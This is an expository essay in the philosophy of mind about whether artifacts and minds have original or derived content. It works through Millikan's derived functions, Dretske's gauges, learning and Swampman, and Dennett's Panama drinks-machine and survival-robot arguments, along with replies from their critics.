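2. The inventor's mechanisms produce an intention to build a device and to open cans with it. This intention has the derived function of bringing about both things.
3. The inventor builds the device as a step towards opening cans. The device therefore inherits the function of opening cans.

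In terms of the three clauses, the intention is *m*, the device is *m\**, F1 is getting the device built, and F2 is getting cans open. Millikan holds without restriction that "every artifact produced for a purpose has that purpose" among its proper functions.

The device can have this function even if it never opens a can. Millikan cites the example of Christopher Robin, the boy in the Winnie-the-Pooh stories, who made a brake for his train and called it very good, though it hadn't worked yet. She finds it funny that he calls it very good, but accepts that it is a brake. Similarly, a fuel gauge that has been faulty since it left the factory still has the function of showing the fuel level.

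According to *Millikan's teleosemantic machinery*, the intention of someone who merely uses a tool can also give it a function. When someone uses a screwdriver to drive a particular screw into a particular piece of wood, the screwdriver inherits the function of doing that. But the user didn't produce the screwdriver, so the case doesn't fit Roloff's third clause very well. We might say instead that the user produces the screwdriver's movement, and that this movement inherits the function. The same doubt applies to the driver who uses her fuel gauge to measure water, since she didn't make the gauge.

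Most artifacts are also modelled on earlier ones. *Meaning naturalised* (2019), a course handout on Millikan's book, explains that mass-produced items are copies of a prototype, not of one another. If manufacturers keep making screwdrivers of a certain design because earlier ones turned screws, then turning screws is a direct proper function of the new ones. A screwdriver can therefore get the same function from both its maker's intention and the history of copying.

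An artifact's direct and derived functions can also differ. Suppose a company designs a lamp to repel mosquitoes. The lamp has no effect on mosquitoes, but people like its soft light and keep buying it, so the company keeps making it. Repelling mosquitoes is a derived function of the lamp as long as the company still intends each lamp to do so. It is not a direct function, because no earlier lamp repelled a mosquito. The lamp's direct function is to give a pleasant light, since that effect explains why the company keeps copying the design.

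Millikan's own example of conflicting functions is a lie. Speakers and hearers go on using statements partly because hearers often gain true beliefs from them, so producing true beliefs is a function of the form of words. A liar utters those words to produce a false belief, which gives the utterance a second function that conflicts with the first. Millikan doesn't say that either function cancels the other. Philosophers of technology have disagreed since 1998 about which of these two kinds of function, if either, is *the* function of an artifact.

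### Is the idea an ad hoc addition?

Some critics, including Justin Garson (2019, quoted in Roloff), think that Millikan introduced derived functions merely to rescue her theory from counterexamples. Garson says that Millikan first restricts direct functions to copied things, then uses a second distinction to give functions "of a lesser rank" to things that were not copied. He accepts that this covers the cases, but he would prefer a single theory that covers them without the second distinction.

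Garson and Papineau, in *Teleosemantics, Selection and Novel Contents*, offer such a theory, on which a thing can gain a function by lasting longer than its competitors. They imagine a rat among red things, which are edible, and blue things, which are not. One connection in its brain makes it feed when it meets something red, and another when it meets something blue. Because only the first brings a reward, the rat's brain keeps that connection and loses the other. On their view, the surviving connection now has the function of causing feeding and its activity can represent food, so the rat has gained a new function and a new representation within its own lifetime.

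Roloff doesn't deny that there may be functions of this kind, but he argues that Millikan's derived functions were never a separate theory. A chameleon's mechanism has a relational function because of what past mechanisms did. The claim that it is supposed to produce brown on this branch states that relational function and mentions the branch. The claim that the brown colour is supposed to hide the chameleon mentions the rest of what the mechanism is supposed to do. Millikan herself says that the new terms add nothing to her original definition. Roloff also thinks that anyone who accepts Garson's functions will need the same terms, since some things that last because of their effects will have relational effects too.

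Garson also doubted that derived functions could explain a wide range of content. A bee can represent a new location by varying the angle of its dance, but it can't represent communism that way. Roloff answers that this is a limit of bee dances, not of derived functions. Humans plausibly have a mechanism whose function is to form a concept of whatever they have just encountered. When someone first hears about democracy, this mechanism is supposed to form a concept of democracy, and the concept inherits the function of gathering and storing information about democracies. This answer fits the definition of derived functions, but psychologists would have to establish whether people have a mechanism with so general a function.

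Philosophers also disagree about addiction. When an action has a rewarding result, the brain normally releases dopamine, which strengthens the connections that led to the action. Nicotine, alcohol and amphetamines trigger the release directly. Garson and Papineau argue that the connections a drug strengthens have the function of making the person seek the drug, and that this function doesn't derive from the normal working of the learning system. Roloff appeals to the third clause of the definition, arguing that dopamine still strengthens connections in the usual way and only the cause of its release is unusual, so the process is close enough to the Normal one for its products to have derived functions. This would show that the connections have some derived function, but not that this function is to make the person seek the drug.

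In *Teleological functional explanations*, Capraru makes the more basic objection that Millikan hasn't explained why direct and derived functions are functions of the same kind. One could say without contradiction that the chameleon's mechanism is for camouflage and has always worked by producing matching colours, but that the colour it has just produced has no function. If so, the claim that products inherit functions is a separate assumption. Perhaps only the match between skin and background has a function, and chameleons have reproduced that match many times. Capraru replies that this suggestion doesn't work for a pen, which matches nothing when a factory makes it, long before anyone uses it.

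Roloff replies that all proper functions depend on a history of selection, and that the theory isn't flawed if some are relational and others aren't. Pens, like hammers, have ordinary direct functions because manufacturers copy them. For the very first pen, which had no earlier pen to copy, a defender of Millikan could say that the relation holds between an intention and its fulfilment, not between a pen and its surroundings. People had long made things to fulfil their intentions, and the first pen was another instance.

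But the idea that derived functions are only redescriptions has a drawback, which Millikan accepts. She says that the brown colour has a proper function only as part of a relation between skin and background, not "all by itself". Capraru is therefore right that one cannot determine the colour's function from the colour alone, but it doesn't follow that Millikan needs a second theory to explain that function.

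### Derived functions and borrowed content

Searle and Millikan use the word "derived" differently. Searle says that a sentence has derived intentionality because beings with original intentionality give it its content. Millikan says that a product has a derived function because its producer already had that function. The producer need not have a mind, and its own states need not be about anything. For example, a chameleon's pigment mechanism passes on a function even though the mechanism has no content.

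Derived functions are common in nature. In one of Millikan's examples, young sea otters learn to eat whatever their mothers eat. If the mother eats sea urchins, the pup acquires a state with the derived function of making it gather and eat sea urchins, and if she eats abalone, the state's function is to make the pup eat abalone. People's beliefs can also have derived functions. Kingsbury imagines being the first person ever to believe that there is play-dough stuck to her computer mouse. This belief has no ancestors of its own type, so its function derives from the mechanisms that formed it. If a derived function were enough to make content borrowed, the content of every new human belief would be borrowed, yet beliefs are among Searle's standard examples of states with original intentionality.

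The fuel gauge and the belief acquired their functions differently. Suppose an engineer builds a single gauge to a new design. Its function is to show the fuel level because the engineer intended it to do that. Apart from the content of that intention, nothing in the gauge's history explains why the needle should represent the fuel level rather than the height of the float. On both Millikan's theory and Searle's, the gauge's content comes from a person.

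Content can still be original, however, when somebody's intention helped to produce it. If a teacher intends her pupil to believe that Paris is the capital of France, and she succeeds, the belief is still the pupil's own. Its function comes from the pupil's mechanisms for forming and using beliefs, and would have been the same if the pupil had learned the fact by chance from a map. For a designed thing, the question is whether the function that fixes its content depends on what its makers' intentions were about. Copied artifacts are hard to classify because the history of copying can give them a function that nobody intended, as with the lamp, but people's desires still help explain why the copying continues.

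Searle and Millikan also disagree about sentences. For Searle, the French sentence "J'ai grand soif" is a clear case of borrowed content. Millikan denies that the intentionality of public language comes from the intentionality of thought. She compares the sentence forms of a language to bee dances and to the thump a rabbit makes to signal danger. Sentence forms have functions because their effects on hearers have kept both speakers and hearers using them, whether or not anyone understands what those functions are. A particular speaker's purpose in uttering a sentence is an additional source of function.

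Millikan's theory makes original content depend on history. She imagines a molecule-for-molecule double of you that has just come together by accident. On her theory, its heart is not for pumping blood, and when it scratches an itch, the scratching has no function. By the first clause of the definition, the double's intentions would have no functions to pass on, so if it built a can opener, the device wouldn't be for opening cans. Searle, who traces intentionality to the causal powers of the brain, has no reason to deny that the double has thoughts about cans. Millikan compares the double's heart to fool's gold, which only looks like gold. She says she is giving a theory of what functions are, as chemists did for water when they found that it is H2O, rather than analysing the ordinary concept. On that view, she can be right even if most people would say the double's heart is for pumping blood.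 But someone who finds it obvious that the double could think about cans has a reason to look for another theory of content.

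## Dretske on instruments and minds, 1985 to 1995

Fred Dretske, an American philosopher who had trained as an engineer, also made content depend on history, but he started from gauges and thermostats rather than hearts and bees. The course page *Robot Intentionality III*, from Texas A&M University–Corpus Christi, describes his response to Searle's Chinese room. Dretske granted that following rules about symbols doesn't give them meaning, and asked what would. His answer combines a natural connection between a state and something in the world, which is very common, with a function, which is less common.

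### Indication and function

Dretske calls the natural connection indication. As Stich (1990) explains in *Building Belief*, one thing indicates another if it occurs only when the other does, and some real dependency accounts for this. The dependency may be local. A ringing doorbell indicates that someone is at the door in a neighbourhood where only people press doorbells, but not where animals often press them. Like Grice's natural meaning, indication can't be false, so if nobody is at the door, the bell did not indicate that somebody was.

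A single state usually indicates many things. Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, give the example of a tree whose fifth ring is unusually wide. The ring indicates that the tree grew vigorously in its fifth year. If the tree stood in dry country, the ring also indicates that the year was wet.

A state can indicate several things, and Dretske uses its function to determine which one it represents. As McIntyre (1999) reports in *Naturalizing Phenomenology?*, Dretske's *Naturalizing the Mind* (1995) holds that something represents a property, such as temperature or speed, if and only if it has the function of indicating that property in some range of objects. A long run of thermometer readings below freezing may also indicate that shops are about to sell more sweaters, but a thermometer represents only the temperature, because that is what people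 make it to show.

An instrument's function determines which property it represents, but not which object has that property. If a mechanic moves a speedometer from my car to yours, it represents the speed of your car. If it isn't connected to any car, it can still represent a speed, though not the speed of anything in particular.

### Three types of representational system

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske distinguishes three types of representational system by asking where the indication comes from and where the function comes from.

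In Type I systems, people supply both the function of the symbols and their connection with what they represent. Suppose someone explains a basketball game by moving coins and pieces of popcorn around a table. Everyone agrees that one coin is the centre and one piece of popcorn is a defender, and this agreement gives the objects their function. But a coin has no natural connection with basketball. It ends up in the right place only if the person moving it knows where the player was and wants to show that. The printed timetable that lists a withdrawn train is similar.

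Type II systems are instruments, in which the indication is natural but people assign the function. The pointer of an electric fuel gauge moves with the fuel level whether or not anyone is looking. It also moves with the current in the wire from the tank. We gave it the job of showing the fuel level because that is what we want to know, but an electrician could use the same pointer to measure the current. The pointer would then represent the current, although the gauge had not changed.

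Type III systems are natural in both respects, because evolution or learning gives an indicator its function. Richardson (1996), in *Meaning, Functions, and the Promise of Indicator Semantics*, gives the example of a cat called Zoey. As a kitten, she found food whenever she happened to check her dish after hearing the sound of someone pouring food into it. An internal state that accompanied this sound came to make her run to the dish. Marbles pouring into a bowl can now set off the same state, which then misrepresents, because its function is to indicate the sound of food.

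On this classification, only part of an instrument's content is borrowed. According to the course page, Dretske held that a compass bought at a hardware store has original intentionality. Its needle carries information about the direction of north whether or not anybody interprets it. If a magnet in someone's pocket pulls the needle aside, the needle is still responding to the magnetic field around it, so its reading is wrong only because people gave it the job of showing north.

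### A speedometer and a change of tyres

A speedometer shows how much depends on the function. Suppose that it works by counting turns of the axle, and that its maker expected tyres with a circumference of 2.00 metres:

speed = turns per minute × 2.00 metres

At 500 turns a minute the car covers 1,000 metres a minute, or 60 km/h, so the maker printed "60" at that point on the dial. The owner then fits tyres with a circumference of 2.20 metres. At 500 turns a minute the car now covers 1,100 metres a minute, or 66 km/h, but the pointer is still at 60.

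No part of the speedometer is defective. Whether the reading is correct depends on what job the pointer has:

| Function of the pointer | What its position represents | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| To show how fast the axle is turning | 500 turns a minute | Yes |
| To show the car's speed, by the maker's numbers | 60 km/h | No, because the car is doing 66 |
| To show the car's speed, by numbers the owner has painted on for the new tyres | 66 km/h | Yes |

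The axle, the pointer and the road are the same in all three rows. We can't choose between the rows by asking what the pointer's position correlates with most reliably, because the answer is the axle's rotation, and by that test a change of tyres could never make a reading false.

Calibration doesn't decide the matter either. Jun (2015), in *Dretske on Introspection and Knowledge*, describes Dretske's example of a pressure gauge whose markings nobody can read. To find out what a pointer position means, you measure the pressure independently while the gauge is working properly. A mechanic who tried this with the speedometer would get 60 with the old tyres and 66 with the new ones. She could tell which result counts only if she already knew which tyres the speedometer was for.

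Dretske used a speedometer of this kind in *Naturalizing the Mind*. In his version, the manufacturer leaves the owner to write in the numbers to suit the car's tyres. The same pointer position is marked "60" in a car with large tyres and "50" in a car with normal ones. Jun reports that, for Dretske, this position has two functions. Its systemic function is to indicate how fast the axle is turning, which comes from the system it belongs to and is the same in both cars. The owner's numbers add an acquired function, which is to indicate a particular speed.

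If the speedometer in the car with the wrong tyres has the function of showing both the axle's rate of rotation and the car's speed, its pointer correctly represents the axle's rate and misrepresents the car's speed. But somebody must have assigned it the function of showing the axle's rate. If the maker wanted it to show only the car's speed, the pointer indicates the axle's rate without representing it, just as a fuel gauge indicates the current in its wire.

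Skokowski gives a slightly different version of the distinction in *Review of Naturalizing the Mind*. In his example, a dial with no markings already represents the car's speed, and the markings put this in a form that someone can use. Nussbaum (1999) notes in *Dretske on Introspection* that one could also repaint the dial from miles to kilometres without changing the mechanism. Dretske drew the distinction to separate experience from thought. Evolution gave the senses their functions, while learning provides concepts, much as the owner provides the numbers on the dial. A child who sees a tree for the first time may have the same experience as an adult beside her, but only the adult believes that it is a tree.

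### Triggering and structuring causes

The speedometer has content, but Dretske didn't think this gave it anything like a mind. In *Machines and the mental* (1985), an address to the American Philosophical Association, he said that he lacked many specialised skills but "nothing that is essential to membership in the society of rational agents". He thought even the most sophisticated computers lacked something essential. Their symbols mean something to us, but that meaning makes no difference to what the machine does. A calculator goes from "2 + 2" to "4" because of its circuits, and it would go through the same electrical changes if we took its symbols to be about something else.

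But the same seems true of people. When Fred walks to the kitchen because he believes there is beer in the fridge, electrical signals from his nervous system contract his muscles. A biologist could trace all these signals without mentioning beer. In *Explaining Behavior*, Dretske responds to this problem by distinguishing two kinds of cause.

Lockery and Stich illustrate the distinction between triggering and structuring causes with a thermostat that someone has connected to a garage door. When the day gets warmer, a metal strip in the thermostat bends and closes a circuit, and the door opens. The rise in temperature is the triggering cause, which sets off the process. The structuring cause is whatever explains why the strip's bending opens the garage door rather than turning on the air conditioner. Perhaps the owner found that opening the door cools the house, thought it would be funny,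 or wanted to let the dog out in warm weather.

In an ordinary thermostat, the structuring cause involves an engineer, who connected the strip to the furnace because she knew that the strip bends with the temperature. If she had been wrong and chosen a metal that hardly bends, she would have connected it in the same way. So the fact that the strip indicates temperature helps explain the wiring only because she knew about it. Lockery and Stich remark that this case isn't very interesting for Dretske's purposes, since it leaves the engineer's own beliefs and goals unexplained.

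Dretske thinks that learning can do the engineer's work without her knowledge. His main example is a rat in a box with a light and a lever:

1. Some state in the rat's brain, C, indicates that the light is on. At first C doesn't make the rat press the lever.
2. The rat happens to press the lever while the light is on and gets food. Pressing it in the dark brings nothing.
3. The food strengthens the connection between C and the movement of pressing, M.
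4. This happened to C, and not to some other state, because C occurs when the light is on.
5. Part of the reason why C now causes M is therefore that C indicates the light.
6. C thereby acquires the function of indicating the light, and so it represents the light.

Dretske calls this recruitment. He says that C acquires "a genuine meaning" when what it indicates begins to explain what it does. The experimenter arranged the box, but she needn't know that C exists. Dretske counts the rat's state as a belief, or at least a "proto-belief", and holds that Fred's belief about the beer differs mainly in being part of a much richer network. The signals in Fred's brain trigger his walk to the kitchen, and what they indicate helps explain why such signals came to cause such movements.

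Lockery and Stich compared this scheme with what biologists knew about *Aplysia*, a sea slug. A touch to the slug's siphon, a fleshy spout, excites sensory nerve cells, which excite the motor cells that withdraw its gill. If an experimenter repeatedly pairs the activity of one sensory cell with a shock to the tail, that cell comes to produce a stronger withdrawal, while an unpaired cell does not. Learning strengthens the connection between the paired sensory cell and the motor cells. Each sensory cell can play the part of C because it indicates a touch to one area of the siphon.

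The slug's learning strengthens an existing connection, whereas an electrician installing a thermostat runs a new wire between things that had no connection. Lockery and Stich consider this difference harmless to Dretske's theory, which requires only that what C indicates should explain why learning favoured C over the alternatives. They admit that much less was known about the learning Dretske describes, in which the reward depends on what the animal does. In the slug experiments, the shock came regardless of what the slug did.

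### A machine that learns

If Dretske is right about the rat, an ordinary thermostat falls short because it lacks a suitable history, and it isn't obvious that only animals can have one. In *If You Can't Make One, You Don't Know How It Works* (2009), an essay first published in 1994, he discusses what it would take to make a mind. He says a recipe for thought can't include anybody's interpretations, "not even the attitudes and stances of others", just as a recipe for candy can't list candy as an ingredient. The recipe for thought therefore can't include an engineer's intention that a sensor should mean something. It can include indicators and a learning process, provided that the learning doesn't depend on someone's interpreting the indicators.

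Dretske adds that knowing the recipe for something doesn't always enable you to make it. You can't make a Rembrandt or a hundred-dollar bill in your basement, however perfect your copy looks, because "some recipes require a special cook". Similarly, on a historical theory, an exact copy of a trained brain assembled from spare parts would not thereby have thoughts. This leaves open whether an artifact could go through the training itself.

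A heating controller might have two temperature sensors, one in the hall and one on a sunny windowsill, each weakly connected to the boiler. The engineer adds a program that strengthens whichever connection does more to keep the house near 20 degrees. After a month, the hall sensor controls the boiler, because its readings tracked the temperature of the house, while the windowsill sensor's readings often tracked the sunshine. The engineer may not know which sensor gained control. Her knowledge explains why the controller can learn, but the hall sensor controls the boiler because of what it indicates.

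The hall sensor seems to have acquired its function in the same way as the state in the rat's brain. One difference is that the engineer chose the target of 20 degrees, whereas evolution gave the rat its hunger. A defender of borrowed content could say that the sensor's function derives from the engineer's choice. But the experimenter chose to make food depend on the light, and Dretske doesn't conclude that the brain state's function is assigned. The defender must therefore explain why setting the goal matters more than setting up the situation. The same issue arises for modern neural networks, whose weights come from training.

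### Do evolved functions explain behaviour?

Dretske sharply distinguished learning from evolution. One of his examples is a moth that dives to escape when it hears a bat. Evolution has given a state in the moth the function of indicating bats, so the state can represent them. But he denied that what the state indicates explains why this moth dives. The moth inherited genes that would have connected the state to the same movement even if, in its own lifetime, the state had indicated something else.

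He supports this with an example from the philosopher Elliott Sober. Suppose a teacher admits only children who can read at a certain level. The admission rule explains why everyone in the class reads that well, but not why any particular child does. Similarly, Dretske thinks natural selection explains why there are moths that dive when they hear bats, while each moth's genes explain why that moth does.

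Laurier (1995), in *Fonction d'indication et sélection naturelle*, argues against Dretske that evolved and learned indicator functions have the same explanatory value. One reason to agree is that learning also explains present behaviour by past facts. The rat presses the lever today because of what C indicated during training, and it may keep pressing for a while after the experimenter disconnects the light from the food. The explanation of the rat's behaviour refers to the rat's own past, while the explanation of the moth's behaviour refers to its ancestors' past. Dretske can reply that the rat itself changed in response to the facts, whereas the moth did not. That is a good reason to say that only the rat has learned something, but it is less clear that it gives the rat's content an explanatory role that the moth's lacks.

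Dretske's position looks more awkward if the company copies the controller's learned settings into a thousand new controllers for identical houses. By his reasoning, what the hall sensor indicates would help explain the original controller's behaviour but not the copies' behaviour, although they all work in the same way and for a common reason. If Laurier is right, there is no such difference.

### Stich's objection

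Stephen Stich raised another difficulty for extending the thermostat model to animals. A thermostat's designer decides what the metal strip has the function of indicating, but no one decides this for a state in a rat's brain. Stich doubted that indication and function could determine a single content without such a decision.

Stich describes the wiring of the rat's box. The experimenter closes switch A, which turns on the light and also closes switch B, which connects the lever to the food dispenser. The rat's state C then indicates that the light is on, but also that each switch is closed, that pressing the lever will produce Rat Chow, and that pressing it will produce food. Stich is willing to rule out some more remote candidates for what C represents, such as that the city's power grid is working, but he doesn't know how to choose among the rest. The choice affects what counts as an error.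 If the food dispenser jams, C is correct if it represents that the light is on, but false if it represents that pressing the lever will produce food.

The objection is more troublesome when one thing can pass for another. Monarch butterflies usually taste foul because of a substance they store from the plants they eat. Viceroys, in this example, look like monarchs but taste fine. A bird that has eaten foul-tasting monarchs learns to avoid both species. Lockery and Stich argue that Dretske's formula makes the bird's state represent only foul-tasting monarchs, because they are what taught the bird to avoid butterflies. By the same reasoning, if food followed only some flashes of the light, the rat's state would represent only those flashes. Lockery and Stich find this implausible, since the rat learns about the light in general and its brain can't tell one kind of flash from the other. But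 if the state represents whatever sets it off, a bird that avoids a viceroy has made no mistake, which is the disjunction problem again.

Richardson describes Dretske's partial answer to problems of this kind. Some bacteria in northern waters contain tiny magnets that draw them towards magnetic north, which takes them down and away from oxygen-rich surface water that would kill them. It is unclear whether the magnets have the function of indicating magnetic north or water with little oxygen. If such a creature could also detect the brighter light near the surface, and either the light or the magnetic field could set off the same escape, neither cue would be necessary. Dretske says that the state that produces the escape must then have the function of indicating the harmful water. A critic may reply that the state indicates "magnetic field or light". Dretske answers that a creature capable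 of learning can add new cues to that list indefinitely without changing what the state represents.

This is a reason to think some states represent distant things rather than the cues that reveal them, and it makes the ability to learn important to having content at all. But it doesn't help much with Stich's rat. If the rat learned to respond to a buzzer as well as the light, its state could still represent food, or Rat Chow, or that pressing the lever will bring a reward. New cues may not separate monarchs from viceroys either, since every cue the bird can learn might apply to both. Designed instruments are easier cases because people's purposes for them are specific enough to settle such questions, but a theory of original content can't appeal to those purposes.

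### Swampman and the duplicate car

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson introduced a well-known thought experiment similar to Millikan's accidental double, whose heart isn't for pumping blood. He imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and, by coincidence, produces a creature physically identical to him. The creature, known as Swampman, walks and makes the noises Davidson would make, but it has never learned anything and has no ancestors.

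Lalor (1998), in *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, explains why someone might deny that Swampman's parts have functions. He imagines that a clot blocks one of his arteries and that a double of him appears at that moment. Lalor's heart is failing, but on a historical account of function the double's is not. We are tempted to say that it is failing only because it resembles a human heart. If we judged the double by the anatomy of some other species, we might say that the blocked artery was fine and another part had gone wrong.

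Dretske made the same point with a car. Suppose a heap of metal comes together by accident as an exact duplicate of his Toyota Tercel, including a pointer that looks just like the Tercel's fuel gauge. If the Tercel's pointer is stuck, its gauge is broken. The duplicate's pointer is stuck too, but it can't be broken, because nobody designed it to show the fuel level or has yet used it for that. Likewise, the pointer that looks like a speedometer may track the axle's rate of rotation perfectly, and so indicate that rate, but it can't give a correct or incorrect reading because it has no function. If somebody found the car and started to drive it, the pointers might acquire functions from this use.

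Most people can probably accept this about a car, but it is much harder to accept about a person. Dretske's theory applies to experiences as well as thoughts. McIntyre quotes him as saying that two physically indistinguishable heads could differ so that "one is the seat of thought and experience, the other is not". On this theory, Swampman doesn't experience the redness of a tomato or the pain in his chest, because his senses have no evolutionary history, though he winces and complains exactly as Davidson would. It also follows that when he walks to a fridge and takes out a beer, no belief about beer explains what he does. Dretske meant his theory to show how beliefs can explain behaviour, but it implies that no belief explains the behaviour of someone who, at that moment, works in exactly the same way as a man with beliefs.

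Dretske accepts this consequence. Millikan and others who tie content to history reply that a theory of what content is needn't match our intuitions. The duplicate car gives this reply some support, since we are tempted to call its pointer a fuel gauge but easily give up the idea on reflection. But we may give it up easily because we already think that gauges get their functions from us, and many people don't think of their own pains and beliefs that way.

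Lalor tries to soften this consequence by shortening the history that content requires. Millikan and Neander think Swampman couldn't acquire content just by learning, because learning relies on perceptual abilities that get their functions from evolution. Lalor replies that any causal process can give a creature's states content if it explains why they remain suitably connected with its surroundings. Suppose Swampman appears with his hand already rising as if to brush away a fly. He soon stops if there is no fly, but if there is one, he keeps waving and follows it with his eyes, and the fly's presence helps explain why he continues. Lalor thinks Swampman's states are about the fly by then, so he needs only moments of history. But Lalor agrees that Swampman's states aren't about anything at the instant he appears.

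## Dennett's argument that human content is derived too, and the replies

Searle and Dretske distinguished instruments, whose content comes from people, from minds, whose content does not. Daniel Dennett rejected this distinction in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (1987). He accepted that artifacts have only derived content and argued that the same is true of us.

The argument grew out of a conversation with Jerry Fodor about misrepresentation. Dennett suggested starting with a simple case, a vending machine that accepts a worthless metal disc, or slug, as a coin. Fodor called the case irrelevant, agreeing with Searle that artifacts have only derived intentionality. Until then, Dennett had assumed that Fodor was on his side against Searle.

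### A drinks machine in Panama

Dennett describes an American drinks machine with a device that tests coins. When someone inserts a US quarter, the device goes into an internal state he calls Q, and the machine accepts the coin. A good enough fake coin, or slug, also produces Q. The laws of physics explain both cases equally well, so nothing inside the device makes Q mean "quarter" rather than "quarter or slug". According to Dennett, accepting the slug counts as a mistake only because of what the machine's designers, owners and users intend.

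Now suppose that somebody installs the machine in Panama. A Panamanian quarter-balboa from the years 1966 to 1984 looks different from a US quarter, but it has the same weight, thickness, diameter and metal, because American mints struck both from the same stock. Once the machine's job is to accept balboas, a different set of coins produces errors:

| Coin that produces state Q | In the United States | In Panama |
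|---|---|---|
| US quarter | Correct | Error |
| Quarter-balboa | Error | Correct |
| Slug | Error | Error |

Nothing inside the machine has changed. Dennett agrees with Millikan that selection determines when its states change meaning, and here a person literally does the selecting. If the holder of Panama's Pepsi-Cola franchise chose the machine because it can detect balboas, it correctly identifies the first balboa it accepts. If it arrived by mistake, its first acceptance means nothing, although people may soon find a use for the machine. By the same reasoning, the driver who uses her fuel gauge to measure water has given it a new job, and its reading is correct.

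Searle, Fodor and Dretske could accept all this about a machine, but Dennett says the same about people. He imagines a planet that has schmorses instead of horses. The inhabitants call schmorses "horses", and only a trained biologist with special equipment could tell the two animals apart. If someone moves Jones there from Earth and he sees a schmorse, does he believe falsely that it is a horse, or truly that it is a schmorse? Dennett's opponents think there must be a fact about what Jones believes, even if nobody can discover it. Dennett thinks Jones is in the same position as the drinks machine, and that there may be no such fact.

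### The robot and the sleeper

Dennett next asks the reader to imagine wanting to see the year 2401. You could survive that long only by hibernating in a capsule, which would need power and protection for about four hundred years. A fixed installation couldn't move if someone decided to build a motorway through the site, so you build a giant robot and sleep inside it. Dennett compares the fixed installation to a plant and the robot to an animal.

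Since you will be unconscious, the robot has to make its own plans. It must find energy, avoid dangers, and work out when to cooperate with other robots competing for the same supplies. It will adopt further goals in pursuit of the one you gave it, and some of these may occupy it for a century. Another robot might persuade it to abandon you for some other mission. It will also need to monitor its own states, so it could tell anyone who asked what it thinks they mean. Dennett says such reports would probably be the best evidence of their meaning that we could easily get.

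If every artifact's content is derived, then the robot's is too, and it only seems to plan. Dennett replies that the biologist Richard Dawkins had already described living things in a similar way, as "survival machines" that act quickly and gather information for genes, which can do neither themselves. We may pursue aims that do nothing for our genes, as the robot may do nothing for its sleeper, but we exist because earlier bodies like ours preserved those genes. Dennett concludes that our content is derived from our genes, and that they, not we, are the "Unmeant Meaners".

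The argument can be set out as follows:

1. Anything that exists because it serves another's ends has only derived content.
2. The robot exists because it serves the sleeper's ends, so its content is derived.
3. Human beings exist because they serve the ends of their genes.
4. So human content is derived too.

Anyone who thinks that artifacts borrow their content and people don't faces a dilemma. If premise 1 is true, human content is borrowed too, and if it is false, the robot's content may be as original as ours, even though engineers built the robot for someone else's benefit.

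Rejecting premise 1 doesn't establish that the robot has original content. Searle can reject it and still say that a robot controlled by a program lacks the causal powers that thinking requires. *Artefacts*, a textbook page on Searle and his opponents, takes a similar position. A person synthesised by scientists from ordinary human tissue would be an artifact, but would quite possibly have pains and desires like anyone else's. The page's author is much less willing to say this of a computer that only receives, manipulates and transmits symbols.

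Dretske also rejected the premise. He wrote, in a letter that Dennett quotes, that people could create an artifact that acquired original intentionality, but not one that had it "at the moment of creation". The robot would acquire it by learning during its first days or years of service. Dennett answers with Fodor's question of whether a whistle blows to end practice, after which errors start to count. He adds that if trial and error in one lifetime can give a state its function, trial and error over the history of a species should too. A newly hatched cuckoo tries to roll the other eggs out of the nest. It hasn't learned to do this and surely has no idea why it does it, but there is a reason.

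Dennett restated his view in "The Myth of Original Intentionality" (1990), which Nanay quotes in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines* (2006). Dennett says that signals from the inner ear, for example, are about our orientation relative to gravity only because of their role in keeping the "artifact" going, and that there is no need or room for a more absolute kind of intentionality.

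### Whether natural selection has any content to pass on

Dennett saw that his argument seems to make our literal intentionality depend on a metaphor, since genes can't reason or represent anything. He answers that the design comes from natural selection, and that genes merely benefit from it. Selection has no foresight and represents nothing either, but it can favour a design for one reason rather than another, as it favoured hearts for circulating blood and not for their rhythm. Dennett treats this sensitivity to reasons as a real kind of intentionality. If anything has original intentionality, he says, natural selection does. A shopping list in your head would then have no more original intentionality than one on paper, since both mean what they do because of their role in a larger scheme of purposes.

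Fodor (1996), in *Deconstructing Dennett's Darwin*, argued that the intentionality of minds is quite different from anything that evolutionary adaptation provides. In his reply, *Granny versus mother nature* (1996), Dennett attributes to Fodor the objection that natural selection involves no representation. Fodor made a related point in a 2008 interview that HuffPost later published, saying that "there really isn't a designer". He therefore doubted that breeding, in which people do select animals, was a good model for natural selection.

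Fodor's objection seems right. A new gauge gets its content from an engineer's thought about fuel, but natural selection has no thoughts, so a frog's states can't get their content about flies in that way. Selection helped to produce states with content but had no content itself, unlike the engineers who gave the sleeper's robot its purpose. Dennett replied that the beauty of Darwin's theory is that it explains how meaning can come "by incremental steps, out of the meaningless". But if so, the first creatures whose states meant anything did not borrow that meaning, which is all that original intentionality requires as this debate usually defines it.

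Nanay adds that something isn't derived just because an outside cause helps explain it. His shirt is white partly because he avoided dripping coffee on it that morning, but its colour isn't derived from that. He also argues that selection doesn't determine function in the way a designer does. A designer's plan for a corkscrew is enough to explain what the corkscrew is for. Selection acted on your ancestors' hearts, so it explains the function of your heart only if yours is of the same type.

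Nanay thinks that Dennett has no way to say what makes two traits the same type. Shape won't do, because a malformed heart is still a heart. Appealing to function would be circular, since function is what Dennett has to explain. Common ancestry would put an eagle's wing and an ancient amphibian's foreleg in one type. To separate them, we would have to say that selection has favoured different effects in the two populations, which Nanay regards as another appeal to function. This step is questionable, because a biologist can describe what selection favoured without first calling it a function. If the objection succeeds, it also threatens Millikan's theory. Nanay leaves open whether computers can think, and concludes that philosophers will have to look at how computers work to find out.

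### Origin and continuing dependence

Much of the dispute comes from an ambiguity in the word "derived". It can mean that someone's purposes helped to produce a state, or that what the state represents still depends on how people use or interpret it. The drinks machine's state Q is derived in the first sense, and also in the second, because a new owner can change what Q means without altering the machine.

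In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, the philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa point out that nobody would have had mental images of cars if nobody had invented cars, but the inventor's purposes don't give your image its content. They think Dennett's 1990 paper confuses what a mental image depends on to exist with what gives it its content.

The survival robot seems to depend on people only for its origin. If the sleeper died in the first winter and nobody else knew the robot existed, it would still search for sunlight and turn away from cliffs. If its cliff signal occurred on level ground, the robot would make a pointless detour, whether or not anyone was there to interpret the signal.

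However, continuing dependence can't be the only thing that makes content borrowed. On a historical account of function, a fuel gauge in a scrapyard is still for showing the fuel level, although nobody reads it any more. Its content is still borrowed, since it comes from what the designer had in mind. The same is probably true of the robot's battery indicator. But the robot may also map a river that changed course two centuries after its designers died. They had no thoughts about the river's new course, and at most intended the robot to keep track of its surroundings, whatever those turned out to be.

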